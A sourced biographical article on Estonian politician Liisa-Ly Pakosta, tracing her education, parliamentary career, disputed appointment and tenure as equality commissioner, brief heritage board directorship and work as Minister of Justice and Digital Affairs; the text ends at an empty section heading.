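# The career of Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs

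## What did Liisa Pakosta study, and what did she do before 2015?

Liisa-Ly Pakosta, born in Tallinn in 1969, is an Estonian politician who has been Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs since 23 July 2024. She represents Eesti 200 (Estonia 200), a liberal party she joined in 2023, in the government. She is responsible for courts, prisons, the prosecution service, digital society policy, state information systems, cyber security and telecommunications. Before 2015 she was a museum worker, a Tallinn city official, a magazine editor and, for more than five years, a member of parliament for a conservative party.

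### The Riigikogu and her first party

Pakosta entered Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, as an alternate member in 2009 and again in 2011. An alternate member is a candidate who did not win a seat but is next in line when one falls vacant. The Riigikogu has a single chamber of 101 members, whom voters elect every four years in twelve districts. Each voter picks one candidate, and the vote also counts for that candidate's party. A few candidates win a seat on their own votes. The remaining seats go to candidates whose parties won enough votes in the district or nationwide.

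Vacancies are common because a minister cannot sit in the Riigikogu. The parliament suspends the mandate of any member who joins the government, and an alternate takes the seat while the minister is in office. When the minister returns, an alternate has to leave. In July 2024, the Riigikogu announced that Kaja Kallas and Mart Võrklaev had left the government and regained their seats, which ended the mandates of two alternates. Pakosta and three other new ministers had their mandates suspended when they joined the government. A seat also opens when a member resigns or dies, and the alternate who fills it can normally stay until the next election.

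Her first party has gone by several names. In 2006 the conservative Pro Patria Union merged with Res Publica, a younger party of the right, to form the Pro Patria and Res Publica Union, or IRL from its Estonian initials. In 2018 IRL renamed itself Isamaa, Estonian for "fatherland". The Estonian Government's official biography of Pakosta lists her as a member of IRL from 2000 to 2015. IRL did not exist in 2000, so the first date must refer to Pro Patria, and the 2006 joining date given in other accounts is probably the date of the merger. Some of those accounts also list her as a member until 2023, which is hard to reconcile with her own later statement that she left politics in the mid-2010s.

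### Education

Pakosta grew up in Soviet-occupied Tallinn. In a speech of June 2023, an extract of which appears in PACE's *Ms Liisa-Ly PAKOSTA*, she recalled the Olympic sailing regatta held there in 1980, when for a few days children could get chewing gum and bananas. (PACE is the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, where she had first served in 2014.)

Pakosta's first degree was in history, from the University of Tartu in 1993. She specialised in ethnology, the study of how peoples live and what they make, and minored in pedagogy, according to *Liisa Pakosta appointed new director of National Heritage Board*, a 2022 report by the public broadcaster ERR. ERR describes the degree as equivalent to a master's, which is how Estonia treats the long university diplomas of that period. A speaker's biography for an Estonian human rights conference, *Liisa Pakosta*, lists the degree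 as an MA in philosophy, probably by mistake, since the government and ERR both say it was in history.

She then studied heritage conservation at doctoral level at the Estonian Academy of Arts and earned a certificate from the academy's restoration school. It seems unlikely that she finished the doctorate, since ERR mentions only the studies and the government's account of her education omits the academy.

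Pakosta took a master's degree in law at Tallinn University in 2021, 28 years after her history degree, and began doctoral studies in law at Tartu in 2022. Her 2025 speaker biography for the e-Governance Conference, *Liisa-Ly Pakosta*, lists the doctorate as still in progress. Neither the government nor ERR gives the subject of her thesis or doctoral project.

Pakosta had no law degree during her first period in parliament or for most of her time as equality commissioner (2015–2022), the independent official who monitors Estonia's two equality laws. She earned one while in that office and was justice minister three years later.

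### Museums, city government and publishing

The government's list of her jobs begins in 1984, the year she turned fifteen, and groups together her work over the next decade as a kindergarten teacher, museum educator and hotel administrator. According to ERR, her museum employers included the Nordic Museum in Stockholm, the Museums Council and the Estonian Open Air Museum. She also went on expeditions with the Estonian National Museum within Estonia and to Mari El, a Russian republic on the Volga whose native people speak a language distantly related to Estonian. ERR does not date these jobs or expeditions, and some may have been after 1994.

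Pakosta was an information clerk at the Foreign Ministry in 1994–1995, then director of Tallinn's tourist information enterprise until 1997. That year she joined the city government as head of its information and development department. She took over the city's heritage department in 1998 and was deputy mayor from 1999 to 2001.

According to ERR, Pakosta was in charge of heritage protection and culture as deputy mayor, while the human rights conference biography lists education and ethnic affairs (presumably relations with Tallinn's large Russian-speaking population). Both may be right, since a deputy mayor can hold several briefs or change briefs during a term. If the government's date for her party membership is correct, she was already deputy mayor when she joined Pro Patria.

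After city hall, she worked for three years from 2002 as a project manager at the Academy of Arts. From 2004 to 2008 she worked in commercial publishing, as a board member of the book club company Suur Eesti Raamatuklubi and editor-in-chief at the magazine publisher Ühinenud Ajakirjad. She stayed in politics as a member of Tallinn City Council from 2005 to 2009. She returned to public administration in 2008 and headed the planning department at the Interior Ministry, which was then responsible for land-use planning, until 2009.

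Heritage is the most common subject in this list, and she continued to work on it in parliament and afterwards. Most of her management experience was in municipal posts that she held for a year or two each.

### In parliament from November 2009

Pakosta stood for IRL in the 2007 election in the Tallinn district of Kesklinn, Lasnamäe and Pirita. She won 313 votes, which was enough to put her in line for a seat as an alternate member. Mart Laar, who headed the party's group in the new parliament, won 9,237 in the same district. According to Riigikogu Kantselei's *XI Riigikogu stenogrammiköidete register* (2012), the parliamentary chancellery's index to the verbatim records of the 11th Riigikogu, Ott Lumi, who had 324 votes in that district, entered parliament as an alternate on 5 April 2007, the day a new government took office. He resigned in November 2009, and Pakosta took the oath on 9 November,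 the day after his mandate ended. By February 2011, six of IRL's 19 sitting members were alternates.

In 2011 she ran in the neighbouring district of Haabersti, Kristiine and Põhja-Tallinn and took 1,414 votes, more than four times her earlier total. She again did not win a seat, although two IRL candidates in other districts, Indrek Raudne and Reet Roos, won seats with fewer than 900 votes each. Riigikogu Kantselei's *XII Riigikogu stenogrammiköidete register* (2015) records that six IRL members became ministers on 5 April 2011 and that six IRL alternates, including Pakosta, took seats the next day.

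An alternate who takes a minister's seat can lose it whenever the government changes. When the government changed on 26 March 2014 and IRL went into opposition, six of its ministers returned to the Riigikogu and six of its alternates left the same day. Pakosta stayed because three of the party's elected members had by then given up their seats permanently, which left room for three alternates, including her.

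Her committee work was mainly on social and cultural affairs. She sat on the Social Affairs Committee in the 11th Riigikogu, and on the European Union Affairs Committee and the Cultural Affairs Committee in the 12th. She is listed on both at the start and end of the 12th Riigikogu's term. The human rights conference biography mentions an "Education Committee" instead, but the Riigikogu had no committee of that name, and the Cultural Affairs Committee handles education.

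She also became deputy chair of the parliament's anti-corruption committee, whose tasks include checking senior officials' declarations of interests. She replaced her party colleague Erki Nool some time between May 2011 and the end of March 2013. When a new Anti-Corruption Act came into force on 1 April 2013, the Riigikogu re-established the committee, keeping the Social Democrat Andres Anvelt as chair and Pakosta as his deputy. Pakosta was no longer a member after the committee's membership changed in April 2014, a month after IRL had left the government. IRL's former interior minister, Ken-Marti Vaher, became chair, and a Social Democrat became deputy chair.

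None of her official biographies credits her with a bill of her own. Her work in these years again points most clearly to an interest in heritage. ERR reports that she chaired the parliament's Heritage Association. She also joined the Culture Ministry's expert group for a new Heritage Conservation Act, which the Riigikogu passed in February 2019, after she had left parliament. From 2013 to 2015 she was on the supervisory board of the Open Air Museum, where she had once worked.

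### The Council of Europe and the end of her term

Her last parliamentary role was in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments. The Council is separate from the European Union and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Pakosta joined the assembly on 7 March 2014 as head of the Estonian delegation and sat with the centre-right European People's Party. In late June 2014 she became a substitute, and she remained one until 21 June 2015. IRL's move into opposition may explain the change, though PACE gives no reason for it.

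Throughout her time in the assembly, she served on its committee for social affairs and health, and at first also on its political affairs committee. On 29 September 2014 she joined the Committee on Equality and Non-Discrimination, her earliest recorded post devoted specifically to equality. Nine months later she took charge of equality matters in Estonia.

Sources give different dates for her departure from the Riigikogu. The government gives 2014, which is too early, because Riigikogu Kantselei lists her as a member on 19 February 2015. Other accounts give 3 July 2015, which would mean she also served for a few months in the 13th Riigikogu, elected that March. Her dates in the Council of Europe's assembly are consistent with the July date but do not prove it, since delegates can keep their seats for some months after a national election.

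On 3 July, the Minister of Social Protection, Margus Tsahkna of IRL, named Pakosta equality commissioner, according to Kelly Grossthal, writing for the Estonian Human Rights Centre. Pakosta was still an alternate member of parliament, so when Vaher later left for a job at the European Court of Auditors, his seat fell to her. According to ERR News' *Equality commissioner decides not to accept Riigikogu seat*, she turned it down, saying that she had left politics two years earlier and could be more useful where she was. The seat went to Tarmo Kruusimäe.

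## What did she do as equality commissioner, and why was her appointment disputed?

Pakosta was Estonia's equality commissioner from 3 October 2015 until 2022, longer than she has held any other public office. The commissioner oversees employers, public bodies and private businesses, and advises people who think they have suffered discrimination. The leader of her own party chose her, and 13 organisations challenged how he did it.

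### The office in 2015

Estonia has two equality laws. The Gender Equality Act of 2004 bans sex discrimination in nearly all of public life. The Equal Treatment Act, in force since 2009, protects some groups more than others, which Grossthal describes in *Prohibition of discrimination* as a hierarchy. It covers ethnic origin, race and colour in housing, health care, education and shops as well as at work, but covers religion or belief, age, disability and sexual orientation only in employment and vocational training. A landlord could therefore turn away a tenant for being gay without breaking the Act.

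The minister responsible for equality appoints the commissioner to a five-year term. According to *Non discrimination Estonia* (2019), a country report for the European Commission, the office is independent in law and in practice, although its funding comes from the Ministry of Social Affairs' budget.

A case begins when someone sends the commissioner facts that suggest discrimination. Under the Equal Treatment Act, the other side must then prove that there was none, and refusing to provide proof counts as an admission. The commissioner investigates and writes a non-binding opinion. She cannot sue on a victim's behalf or join a case already in court. A person who wants compensation has to go to a court or, for work disputes, a labour dispute committee, and can use the opinion as support there. Grossthal reports that the office had made a breakthrough on compensation through labour dispute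 committees and settlements with employers, with amounts ranging from 1,000 to 23,000 euros in 2014.

The office received 192 applications that year, 76 more than in 2013. It had received no extra state funding for the duties the Equal Treatment Act added in 2009, and Norwegian grants that paid for several of its activities and staff were about to run out. In July 2015 the Ministry of Social Affairs proposed letting the commissioner go to court, in her own name or a victim's, but the Ministry of Justice did not approve the proposal.

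### The 2015 competition

The Ministry of Social Affairs opened the competition in March 2015, a month before IRL returned to government. Mari-Liis Sepper, the commissioner since 2010, had decided not to apply for a second term. Tsahkna, by then chairman of IRL as well as minister, named Pakosta on 3 July.

The 13 organisations wrote to Tsahkna four days later. They included the Estonian Human Rights Centre, the Estonian LGBT Association, the Estonian Chamber of Disabled People and the Estonian Women Lawyers Association. According to the Estonian Human Rights Centre's *Confusion around Appointment of New Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner*, they doubted that the selection was transparent and impartial, because well-qualified candidates had dropped out at various stages and the winner had little experience in human rights and equal treatment. After his first answer, they added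 that the ministry had not fixed the criteria at the start and had changed them later.

Tsahkna maintained that the selection had followed the law and that the best candidate had won. His detailed reply, the Estonian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Vastus ühispöördumisele 13 kodanikuühenduse nimel* (2015), describes each round of the competition, and its figures add up to 28 applicants. Ten were eliminated because they had sent no essay and five because their CVs did not meet the requirements. Six more were eliminated after assessors marked the essays, which set out the candidates' vision for the office. Another two were eliminated after telephone interviews and a check on experience, two after face-to-face interviews, and one after references. The last two candidates took part in a mock television debate before eight assessors, who gave most weight to how well they performed. Tsahkna met the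 finalists on 1 July and announced his choice two days later.

Each round only decided who went through to the next. Officials did not carry scores forward or draw up an overall ranking. The ministry had no formal selection committee because it thought it better to have different officials and outside experts judge different rounds. It had a table of everyone's results, but Tsahkna refused to release the scores, saying this could violate the privacy of candidates, assessors and referees.

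Tsahkna's account makes it hard to argue that he steered the early rounds. Sepper herself helped mark the essays and conduct the interviews, and a senior adviser to the Chancellor of Justice, Estonia's ombudsman and constitutional watchdog, was among the assessors at the debate. But it also weakens his claim about the best candidate, because the assessors had found both finalists suitable and ranked neither above the other. The preference for Pakosta, a member of the party he led, was his own. He also named the officials who wrote the criteria but did not say when they wrote them, which left the complaint about changing criteria unanswered.

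The complaint about experience was largely fair. Pakosta had been on the equality committee of the Council of Europe's assembly for nine months, and had also been a member of a Human Rights Support Group, according to the biography *Liisa Pakosta*. She had not worked professionally on discrimination, and would not get her law degree for another six years. Sepper, by contrast, has a master's degree in law from Montpellier, according to Praxis' *Mari-Liis Sepper*.

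At least one signatory, the Estonian Human Rights Centre, had a link to a losing candidate, Kari Käsper, who led the Centre at some point in his career. That is a reason to read the Centre's version with some care, though it does not explain why the other twelve organisations signed.

They also asked Tsahkna about his announcement, which had left sexual orientation out of the list of groups he wanted the new commissioner to protect. He replied that the omission was unintentional and that the same press release contained the full list.

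On 10 July a newspaper that the Estonian Human Rights Centre calls the Estonian Daily (probably *Eesti Päevaleht*) reported that Pakosta had contradicted herself about when she submitted her application. She said the criticism was unfounded. The Centre's account does not give the dates, so it does not show whether she had applied late or had only misremembered.

Several politicians, including a former justice minister, said the selection method had to change. The organisations considered appealing to the Chancellor of Justice and supporting legal action by losing candidates. They also wanted someone other than the minister, such as a committee of experts, to choose the commissioner. Pakosta left IRL after her appointment and took office in October as planned. She seems to have had no legal duty to leave the party, since *Non discrimination Estonia* mentions a ban on party activity for the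 Chancellor of Justice but not for the commissioner.

### Cases and opinions

Applications to the office rose from 209 in 2015 to 332 in 2016 and 471 in 2017, then fell to 304 in 2018. In an earlier edition of her chapter, Grossthal suggests that the number jumped in 2016 because the public was more aware of equal treatment and because Pakosta communicated actively with the public. The second reason is plausible, because the office put out 17 publications, guidelines and similar documents in 2016, and in March of that year Pakosta launched a web portal called "Good employer", which answers questions about situations at work. There is no comparable explanation for the drop in 2018, when applications about disability fell from 87 to 28 and those about sex from 213 to 137, while those about age and ethnic origin rose slightly.

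Sex was the most common ground for applications in both years. About a fifth of applications each year fell outside the commissioner's powers or had no clear ground.

Pakosta's best-documented intervention in a particular dispute was her objection to a draft Names Act that the Interior Ministry circulated in 2019. The draft required a first name to match a person's gender. Pakosta objected that in the Estonian tradition a name does not have to indicate gender, as Grossthal reports in the edition for that year. As commissioner, she could comment on a bill before it reached parliament, without a complaint from an individual.

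Individual opinions are harder to attribute to her. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's *Opinions* page lists 23, only one with a year in its title (2015), and Sepper, Pakosta and Pakosta's successor could all have written some. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, and if it does, several from the middle are probably hers. They deal with school uniform rules, the technology curriculum in basic schools, access to training rooms for disabled people, and whether an employer may recruit only one sex when no special law allows it.

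None of the titles mentions algorithms or automated decisions. The closest is an opinion on job portals that collected jobseekers' personal data and let employers search by it. It is listed near the 2015 title, so it is as likely to be Sepper's as Pakosta's. Artificial intelligence became a prominent subject for the office only later. The Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's *Commissioner's Office in 2025* (2026) describes growing numbers of questions about AI's effects on vulnerable groups, three years after Pakosta left.

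The powers of the office hardly changed during her time there. In August 2017 the Ministry of Social Affairs sent out a bill to extend the Equal Treatment Act to all groups in all areas of life and to give the commissioner an independent role in promoting disabled people's rights. Most ministries and non-governmental organisations supported it, but the Ministry of Justice did not, and the Estonian Council of Churches argued that parts of it conflicted with freedom of religion. The Government Office dropped the bill in February 2019, when the Riigikogu's term was ending. A later proposal, to merge the two equality laws, stalled in 2024, the year Pakosta became minister.

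International bodies repeatedly criticised the weaknesses of the commissioner's office. A February summary from the United Nations (2021) includes a call for more independence and resources, and another United Nations document records the concern of its women's rights committee that the commissioner could not issue binding decisions. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), a Council of Europe body, reviewed Estonia up to December 2021, near the end of Pakosta's time in office. It also called for the commissioner to be fully independent and better resourced, according to ERR News' *Estonia must ramp up fight against discrimination, hate speech*. ECRI praised the effective and collegial relationship between the commissioner and the Chancellor of Justice. The criticisms concern the law and the budget more than Pakosta's own work.

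Her five-year term ended in October 2020, but she was still in office in March 2021. The Government of Estonia's *Minister of Justice and Digital Affairs Liisa-Ly Pakosta* presents 2015–2022 as a single appointment and does not mention a renewal. A second term was possible, since Sepper could have applied for one in 2015. It is unclear whether Pakosta won a new competition in 2020 or the minister extended her appointment. A full second term would have lasted until 2025.

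### Marriage and the pay gap

When Pakosta turned down Ken-Marti Vaher's seat in the Riigikogu in 2017, she sent its members a list of proposals instead. ERR News reports that she asked for a more flexible parental allowance and for people with special needs to have physical access to every state institution. She also wanted to change the first article of the Family Act, which defined marriage as a contract between a man and a woman, to read "a contract between two persons".

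Her position set her apart from the party she had left, which in 2019 joined a coalition that planned a referendum on defining marriage in the constitution as between a man and a woman. She publicly backed same-sex marriage while serving as commissioner, although the Estonian LGBT Association had challenged her appointment. By declining the seat, however, she gave up the chance to introduce the amendment herself.

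Parliament did not act on the idea while she was commissioner. A petition for the same change gathered 35,805 signatures, but in November 2021 the Riigikogu's legal affairs committee declined to start a bill, saying that everyone capable of marrying already had equal access to marriage. Marriage equality became law after the 2023 elections (Estonian Human Rights Centre, 2023).

Pakosta gave her fullest public account of the pay gap on 8 March 2021, International Women's Day, in an interview on the television programme *Plekktrumm*. According to ERR News' *Equality commissioner*, she put the gap at 22 per cent and explained that the figure compares the average pay of all women and all men who work full time in the private sector, whatever their jobs. It therefore does not show that women earn 22 per cent less for the same work.

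She thought part of the gap had a good cause. Many Estonian women work full time, while in some countries with smaller gaps many work half time or not at all. She attributed the rest to culture and to the care of children and elderly parents. The gap widens when women have children, and many turn down senior posts because they have relatives to look after in the evening. Boys and girls also choose different fields of study, which she thought had nothing to do with biology.

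Women ask for up to 500 euros less than men when they negotiate a salary, which Pakosta described as a rational bargain. Using her own life as an example, she said that school and nursery events take place during the working day, and a mother who asks for less pay can more easily get those hours off. The underlying problem, she argued, was that women had moved into paid work during and after the world wars, but society had still not worked out who would look after children and old people.

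This explains well why the average gap can be large even where employers break no law. It is less useful to a woman whose employer pays her less than a male colleague for the same job, which the Gender Equality Act forbids. A bill to let the Labour Inspectorate check for that kind of discrimination reached the Riigikogu in September 2018 but lapsed before the March 2019 election.

### The choice of her successor

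Pakosta left in 2022 to head the National Heritage Board. The Ministry of Social Affairs announced a competition in early October to replace her and chose Christian Veske, who had applied unsuccessfully in 2015. He had started at the ministry as a gender equality specialist in 2009 and later held senior positions at the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency.

The ministry ran this competition differently. According to the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's *Christian Veske Estonia's new gender equality, equal treatment commissioner*, 16 people applied and three reached the last of four rounds. An expert committee under the ministry's secretary general, Maarjo Mändmaa, evaluated the candidates, and for the first time it included representatives of groups that the equality laws protect. Its members included people from the Chancellor of Justice's office, the Government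 Office's centre for senior civil servants, the ministry's Gender Equality Council and the Estonian Chamber of Disabled People, which had signed the 2015 letter of protest. The protesting organisations had wanted an expert committee to replace the minister, but the minister probably still made the appointment.

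## How did she return to politics and become minister in 2024?

Pakosta returned to national politics in March 2023, when she won a seat in the Riigikogu for Eesti 200. Less than five months earlier, she had left the National Heritage Board amid allegations about her spending. She became a minister in July 2024, after Prime Minister Kaja Kallas resigned to become the European Union's foreign policy chief and the coalition parties redistributed several ministries.

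### Three and a half months at the National Heritage Board

Tiit Terik, the culture minister and a member of the Centre Party, appointed Pakosta director general of the board for five years. ERR News reported that he acted on the recommendation of the committee that selects top civil servants. Terik wanted the board to continue its shift from restricting heritage owners to advising them.

The heritage board Pakosta took over was short of money. ERR News' *Layoffs will not solve heritage board budget issues, says acting chief* puts its deficit at the end of 2021 at 200,000 euros. A Culture Ministry adviser blamed the board for creating and filling posts it had not budgeted for. The previous permanent head, Siim Raie, complained that the ministry kept adding tasks, such as licensing a growing number of metal detectors, without adding resources. The board laid off six people in 2022, after deciding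 against pay cuts and a month and a half of unpaid leave. Linda Lainvoo, who ran it until Pakosta arrived, said the layoffs only allowed the board to pay salaries until the end of the year, and that it needed more staff.

Pakosta started on 1 July 2022. On 3 October she announced that she would leave, and her last day was 16 October. She resigned after media allegations that she had misused public funds in the job, according to ERR News' *Minister*. The Culture Ministry had begun an internal audit of her expenses.

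By then Piret Hartman, a Social Democrat, had succeeded Terik, and she discussed the resignation on television that week. Hartman said the ministry's two most senior officials had first met Pakosta to ask for an explanation, and that the audit became necessary because her answers were insufficient. She denied that the audit was meant to remove Pakosta. She believed Pakosta had lost the trust of her own staff and of people working in heritage, and was right to resign.

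The ministry's secretary general, Tarvi Sits, described a different problem, saying that cooperation had not gone smoothly because they disagreed about what the board was for. Jevgeni Ossinovski, a Social Democratic member of parliament and former minister, said that Pakosta's earlier appointment as equality commissioner had been political. His remark concerns the disputed 2015 competition and does not help explain what went wrong in 2022.

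All three critics belonged to either the ministry or Hartman's party. ERR News does not report the audit's result, Pakosta's own account, or which spending was in question. Its report is good evidence that she had lost the ministry's confidence within about three months, but it does not establish that she misused money.

### Eesti 200 and the 2023 election

Eesti 200 was a young party with no seats in parliament. It had formed a few months before the March 2019 election, in which it won no seats, and gained its first council seats, including some in Tallinn, in October 2021. ERR News' *Eesti 200 expanding budget, candidate list for March general election* describes it as socially liberal and generally pro-free-market. In theory, this made it a competitor of the three parties then in government: the Reform Party, the Social Democrats and, to a lesser extent, Isamaa. It had just under 900 members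 in 2022, and its leader, Kristina Kallas, was planning a bigger campaign budget and a new line-up of leading candidates.

The government's biography of Pakosta gives no reason for her move to Eesti 200. The party's social liberalism may have attracted her, as she had asked parliament in 2017 to open marriage to any two persons. Eesti 200 may have wanted her because it was looking for candidates whom voters would recognise. She is not on record as giving either motive.

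She had also been out of elected office for less time than her own account suggests. The Estonian Government lists her as a member of Tallinn City Council from 2015 to 2017, which overlaps with her first years as equality commissioner. She said in 2017 that she had left politics, but she may have meant only party politics.

Eesti 200 put her second, behind Marek Reinaas, on its list of 15 candidates in the Tallinn district of Kesklinn, Lasnamäe and Pirita, according to *Kandidaatide registreerimine XV Riigikogu valimisteks* in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja. She received 1,731 votes, more than five times her 2007 total in the same district, and won a seat at the election itself for the first time.

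Her seat depended on the party's votes, because the few candidates who win on personal votes alone normally need several thousand. It is less clear whether it came from the party's district total or from the nationwide distribution that follows. Either way, she benefited from the party's strong result. Eesti 200 won 13 per cent of the vote and 14 of the 101 seats, according to *Parliamentary Elections in Estonia Confirm Reform Party Rule* (Dudzińska, 2023), written for a Polish foreign policy institute. The Reform Party came first with 37 seats.

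### Back in parliament

The Reform Party, Eesti 200 and the Social Democrats formed a coalition under Kaja Kallas in April 2023. Pakosta became chair of the Riigikogu's European Union Affairs Committee rather than a minister. She had been an ordinary member of the committee a decade earlier. It considers EU proposals and gives parliament's position on them to the government before ministers negotiate in Brussels.

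In the first half of 2024, the EU adopted its AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky the use of an artificial intelligence system is. The Act fell within her committee's field, but her official biography mentions only her post, not any position she took on this or any other EU law.

She also returned to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which lists her as a full representative from 19 June 2023 and again as a member of its equality committee. This time she joined no political group. Her mandate ran until 29 September 2024, two months after she became a minister.

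### From Kallas to Michal

EU leaders chose Kaja Kallas as the Union's next foreign policy chief in late June 2024, and within days the Reform Party picked Kristen Michal to succeed her as prime minister. Michal was the climate minister and had earlier been minister of justice and of the economy. Kallas formally resigned in mid-July. Michal explored a broader coalition but kept the same three parties, according to ABC News' *Estonia's new government is formally appointed*.

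The parties then bargained over ministries. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reported that Riina Sikkut, the Social Democratic health minister, had announced that her party would get a fourth post. More members of parliament had joined the Social Democrats' group since 2023, which strengthened the party's claim to another ministry. Margus Tsahkna, the foreign minister and by then chairman of Eesti 200, denied that the parties had agreed to redistribute posts and insisted that his party would give none up.

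Both got what they wanted because the new cabinet had an additional minister, for infrastructure. The Social Democrats went from three posts to four, and Eesti 200 kept three. On 22 July, the Riigikogu authorised Michal to form a government by 64 votes to 27, according to The Baltic Times' *President appoints Estonia's new govt to office*. The coalition had only 59 seats, according to *Estonia* (2024), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, so at least five of those votes seem to have come from outside the coalition.

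Michal and his ministers took office the next day. Pakosta was one of five newcomers in a cabinet of 14, according to the Government of Estonia's *The new government is in office and will hold a sitting* (2024). The cabinet also included Tsahkna, still foreign minister, who had chosen her as equality commissioner in 2015, and Hartman, now minister of regional affairs and agriculture, who had welcomed her resignation from the Heritage Board less than two years earlier.

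Madis Timpson of the Reform Party, the outgoing justice minister, moved from the government to the Riigikogu. He was sworn in as an alternate member along with Ando Kiviberg of Eesti 200, who presumably took Pakosta's seat. She can reclaim it if she leaves the government before the election due in March 2027. All four Social Democratic ministers have since left the cabinet, but Pakosta was still in office on 26 November 2026, when Daily Baltic's *Keldo, Pakosta and Vahtras to address press at noon* (2026) listed her among the speakers at a government press conference.

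### Why Eesti 200 got the justice ministry

The Reform Party had held the justice ministry since the coalition began in 2023. Kalle Laanet was its first minister in the coalition, according to *Forming a government in Estonia*, a report from the German political foundation KAS, and Timpson replaced him on 1 April 2024. Eesti 200 held foreign affairs, education and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. Tiit Riisalo ran the last of these as Minister of Economic Affairs and Information Technology, according to a cabinet list on the online encyclopaedia Surf Wiki, and his responsibilities included digital affairs.

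In July 2024 the two parties in effect exchanged ministries. The Reform Party gave justice to Eesti 200 and took economic affairs, under Erkki Keldo. Eesti 200 kept the digital half of Riisalo's old job and added digital affairs to the new justice minister's title. Riisalo left the government.

The weak economy is the most likely reason for the exchange. Output had shrunk by 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, and the Reform Party's support had fallen to between 15 and 17 per cent, about half its share at the election, according to OSW. The coalition agreement centred on new taxes, spending cuts and the sale of state companies. The prime minister therefore had good reason to want his own party in charge of economic policy, and Eesti 200 would have needed a ministry of similar importance in return. This is an inference from the outcome of the negotiations, and the parties may have had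 other reasons.

Michal explained the changes publicly in more general terms. The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM confirms changes to responsibilities of ministers* (2024) quotes him saying that the government wanted less bureaucracy, faster planning procedures and more room for innovation and technology, and had redrawn the ministers' responsibilities to reach those goals sooner. The changes followed from the coalition agreement, so all three parties had accepted them, but it is unclear which one first suggested combining digital affairs with justice.

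His reasons give some support to combining justice and digital affairs, because a minister responsible for both legal policy and the state's information systems can change a rule and the software that applies it together. But they would have supported a separate digital minister almost as well, or leaving digital affairs in the economy portfolio, where they had been close to business and innovation policy. The exchange between the parties explains why digital affairs went to the justice minister better than the stated aims do.

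### What the combined office controls

Pakosta had her new title before her responsibilities were brought together in one ministry. On 13 August 2024, when The Baltic Times reported the division of responsibilities, the digital units were still part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. She managed them there while heading her own ministry, and Keldo ran the rest of the economic ministry's work. The government's description of her job does not reliably show when this changed. A version that includes ministers who joined the cabinet later still places the digital units in the economic ministry, and it uses both "Ministry of Justice" and "Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs" for the ministry she heads.

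The same description sets out her powers in some detail.

| Area | The minister's powers |
|---|---|
| Courts | Sets the territory and location of county and administrative courts and the number of judges in each; appoints court chairs, court directors and assistant judges |
| Prosecution service | Proposes a Prosecutor General to the government; appoints the chief state prosecutor and the chief prosecutor; exercises operational supervision over the Prosecutor General's office |
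| Prisons | Appoints and dismisses prison directors; sets the maximum number of people each prison may hold |
| Digital affairs | Plans and carries out digital society policy; organises and supervises digital development and cyber security; coordinates state information systems, including the central network; organises telecommunications |
| Money | Proposes the ministry's budget to the government and decides how to spend it; answers for the proper use of EU funds and other foreign aid; approves the budgets of the ministry's agencies |

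Her influence over the courts is mainly administrative. She decides where they sit and who manages them, but the President appoints the judges. Her control over prisons is more direct, since she can dismiss a director. In digital affairs she mostly coordinates, because many of the state's databases belong to other ministries and agencies.

The combination also gives her two seats in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. She represents Estonia on justice in the Justice and Home Affairs Council, and on information technology and telecommunications in the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council. Earlier, as a committee chair, she helped set the positions that ministers defended at such meetings.

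Michal also gave Pakosta a task largely unrelated to justice or digital affairs: drafting a Gender Equality and Equal Opportunities Act to replace the two laws she had monitored as commissioner. Her experience made her an obvious choice, but the assignment also moved the law from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, which had prepared the previous draft, to the ministry that had withheld its support for stronger equality rules in 2015 and 2017. The new bill was still in preparation in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Pakosta wants equal opportunities bill passed before parliament term ends* (2026).

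## What has she done as minister, including on artificial intelligence?

As minister, Pakosta has argued mostly for fewer and simpler rules. On artificial intelligence, she wants EU law to be easy for small firms to follow, and she wants AI companies to use Estonian texts free of charge. On competition and equality, she inherited drafts and set out to replace them, which added to long delays in both cases.

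### Less regulation

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Pakosta launched a call for proposals named "Put a Stamp on Bureaucracy". That winter she said in a television interview, reported in ERR News' *Justice minister*, that she had received extensive feedback and would take solutions to the cabinet in February because other ministries would have to carry out some of them. She wanted to cut paperwork, plan for technology from the start when writing laws, and apply EU law more narrowly.

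Pakosta complained that Estonia goes further than the EU requires. "Where flexibility was allowed, we have always chosen the strictest option," she said. "Always" is a strong claim, and ERR News quotes no example from her. She added that Estonia had proposed making existing EU rules work before adopting new ones. She called Estonia a "lean state" and did not criticize the size of its civil service.

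Estonia should have adopted an EU competition directive by 2021 but had not done so. ERR News' *Estonia's competition law reform stalls as minister urges major U-turn* put the resulting fine at 600 euros a day, or about 219,000 a year, and said it could rise tenfold if the European Court ruled against Estonia.

In February 2024, the government had sent the Riigikogu a bill that would have let administrative courts fine companies for breaking competition law. The bill passed its first reading in April. Pakosta objected that administrative courts protect people from the state and should not start imposing fines on its behalf. She also argued that the change would require a new court procedure that duplicated an existing one.

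In August she presented two alternatives. One kept the bill's design but had different courts decide on fines. The other treated violations as misdemeanours, which she called the cheapest and most efficient route. She pointed out that data protection and financial supervision already worked this way, and said the European Commission supported the approach.

Jaak Aab, the Social Democrat who chaired the parliament's Economic Affairs Committee, replied that the government would have to approve such large changes to its own bill. Mario Kadastik of the Reform Party, who was steering the bill through the committee, said that if Pakosta's amendments amounted to a new bill, consultation would have to start again. She thought the committee could handle the consultation itself. Some officials warned that preparing a change to the procedure could take at least a year.

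Business groups and the Supreme Court considered both procedures suitable, and businesses preferred hers. The choice was therefore mainly about cost and speed, and changing the plan late was risky while the fines were accumulating. But the original bill might also have been slow, since Aab acknowledged that it required substantial changes to administrative court procedure.

After the European Parliament proposed an EU-wide age limit for social media, with parental consent required from 13, Pakosta said that Estonia did not support banning young people from it, Via Baltica reported.

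### Courts, IT agencies and Tartu Prison

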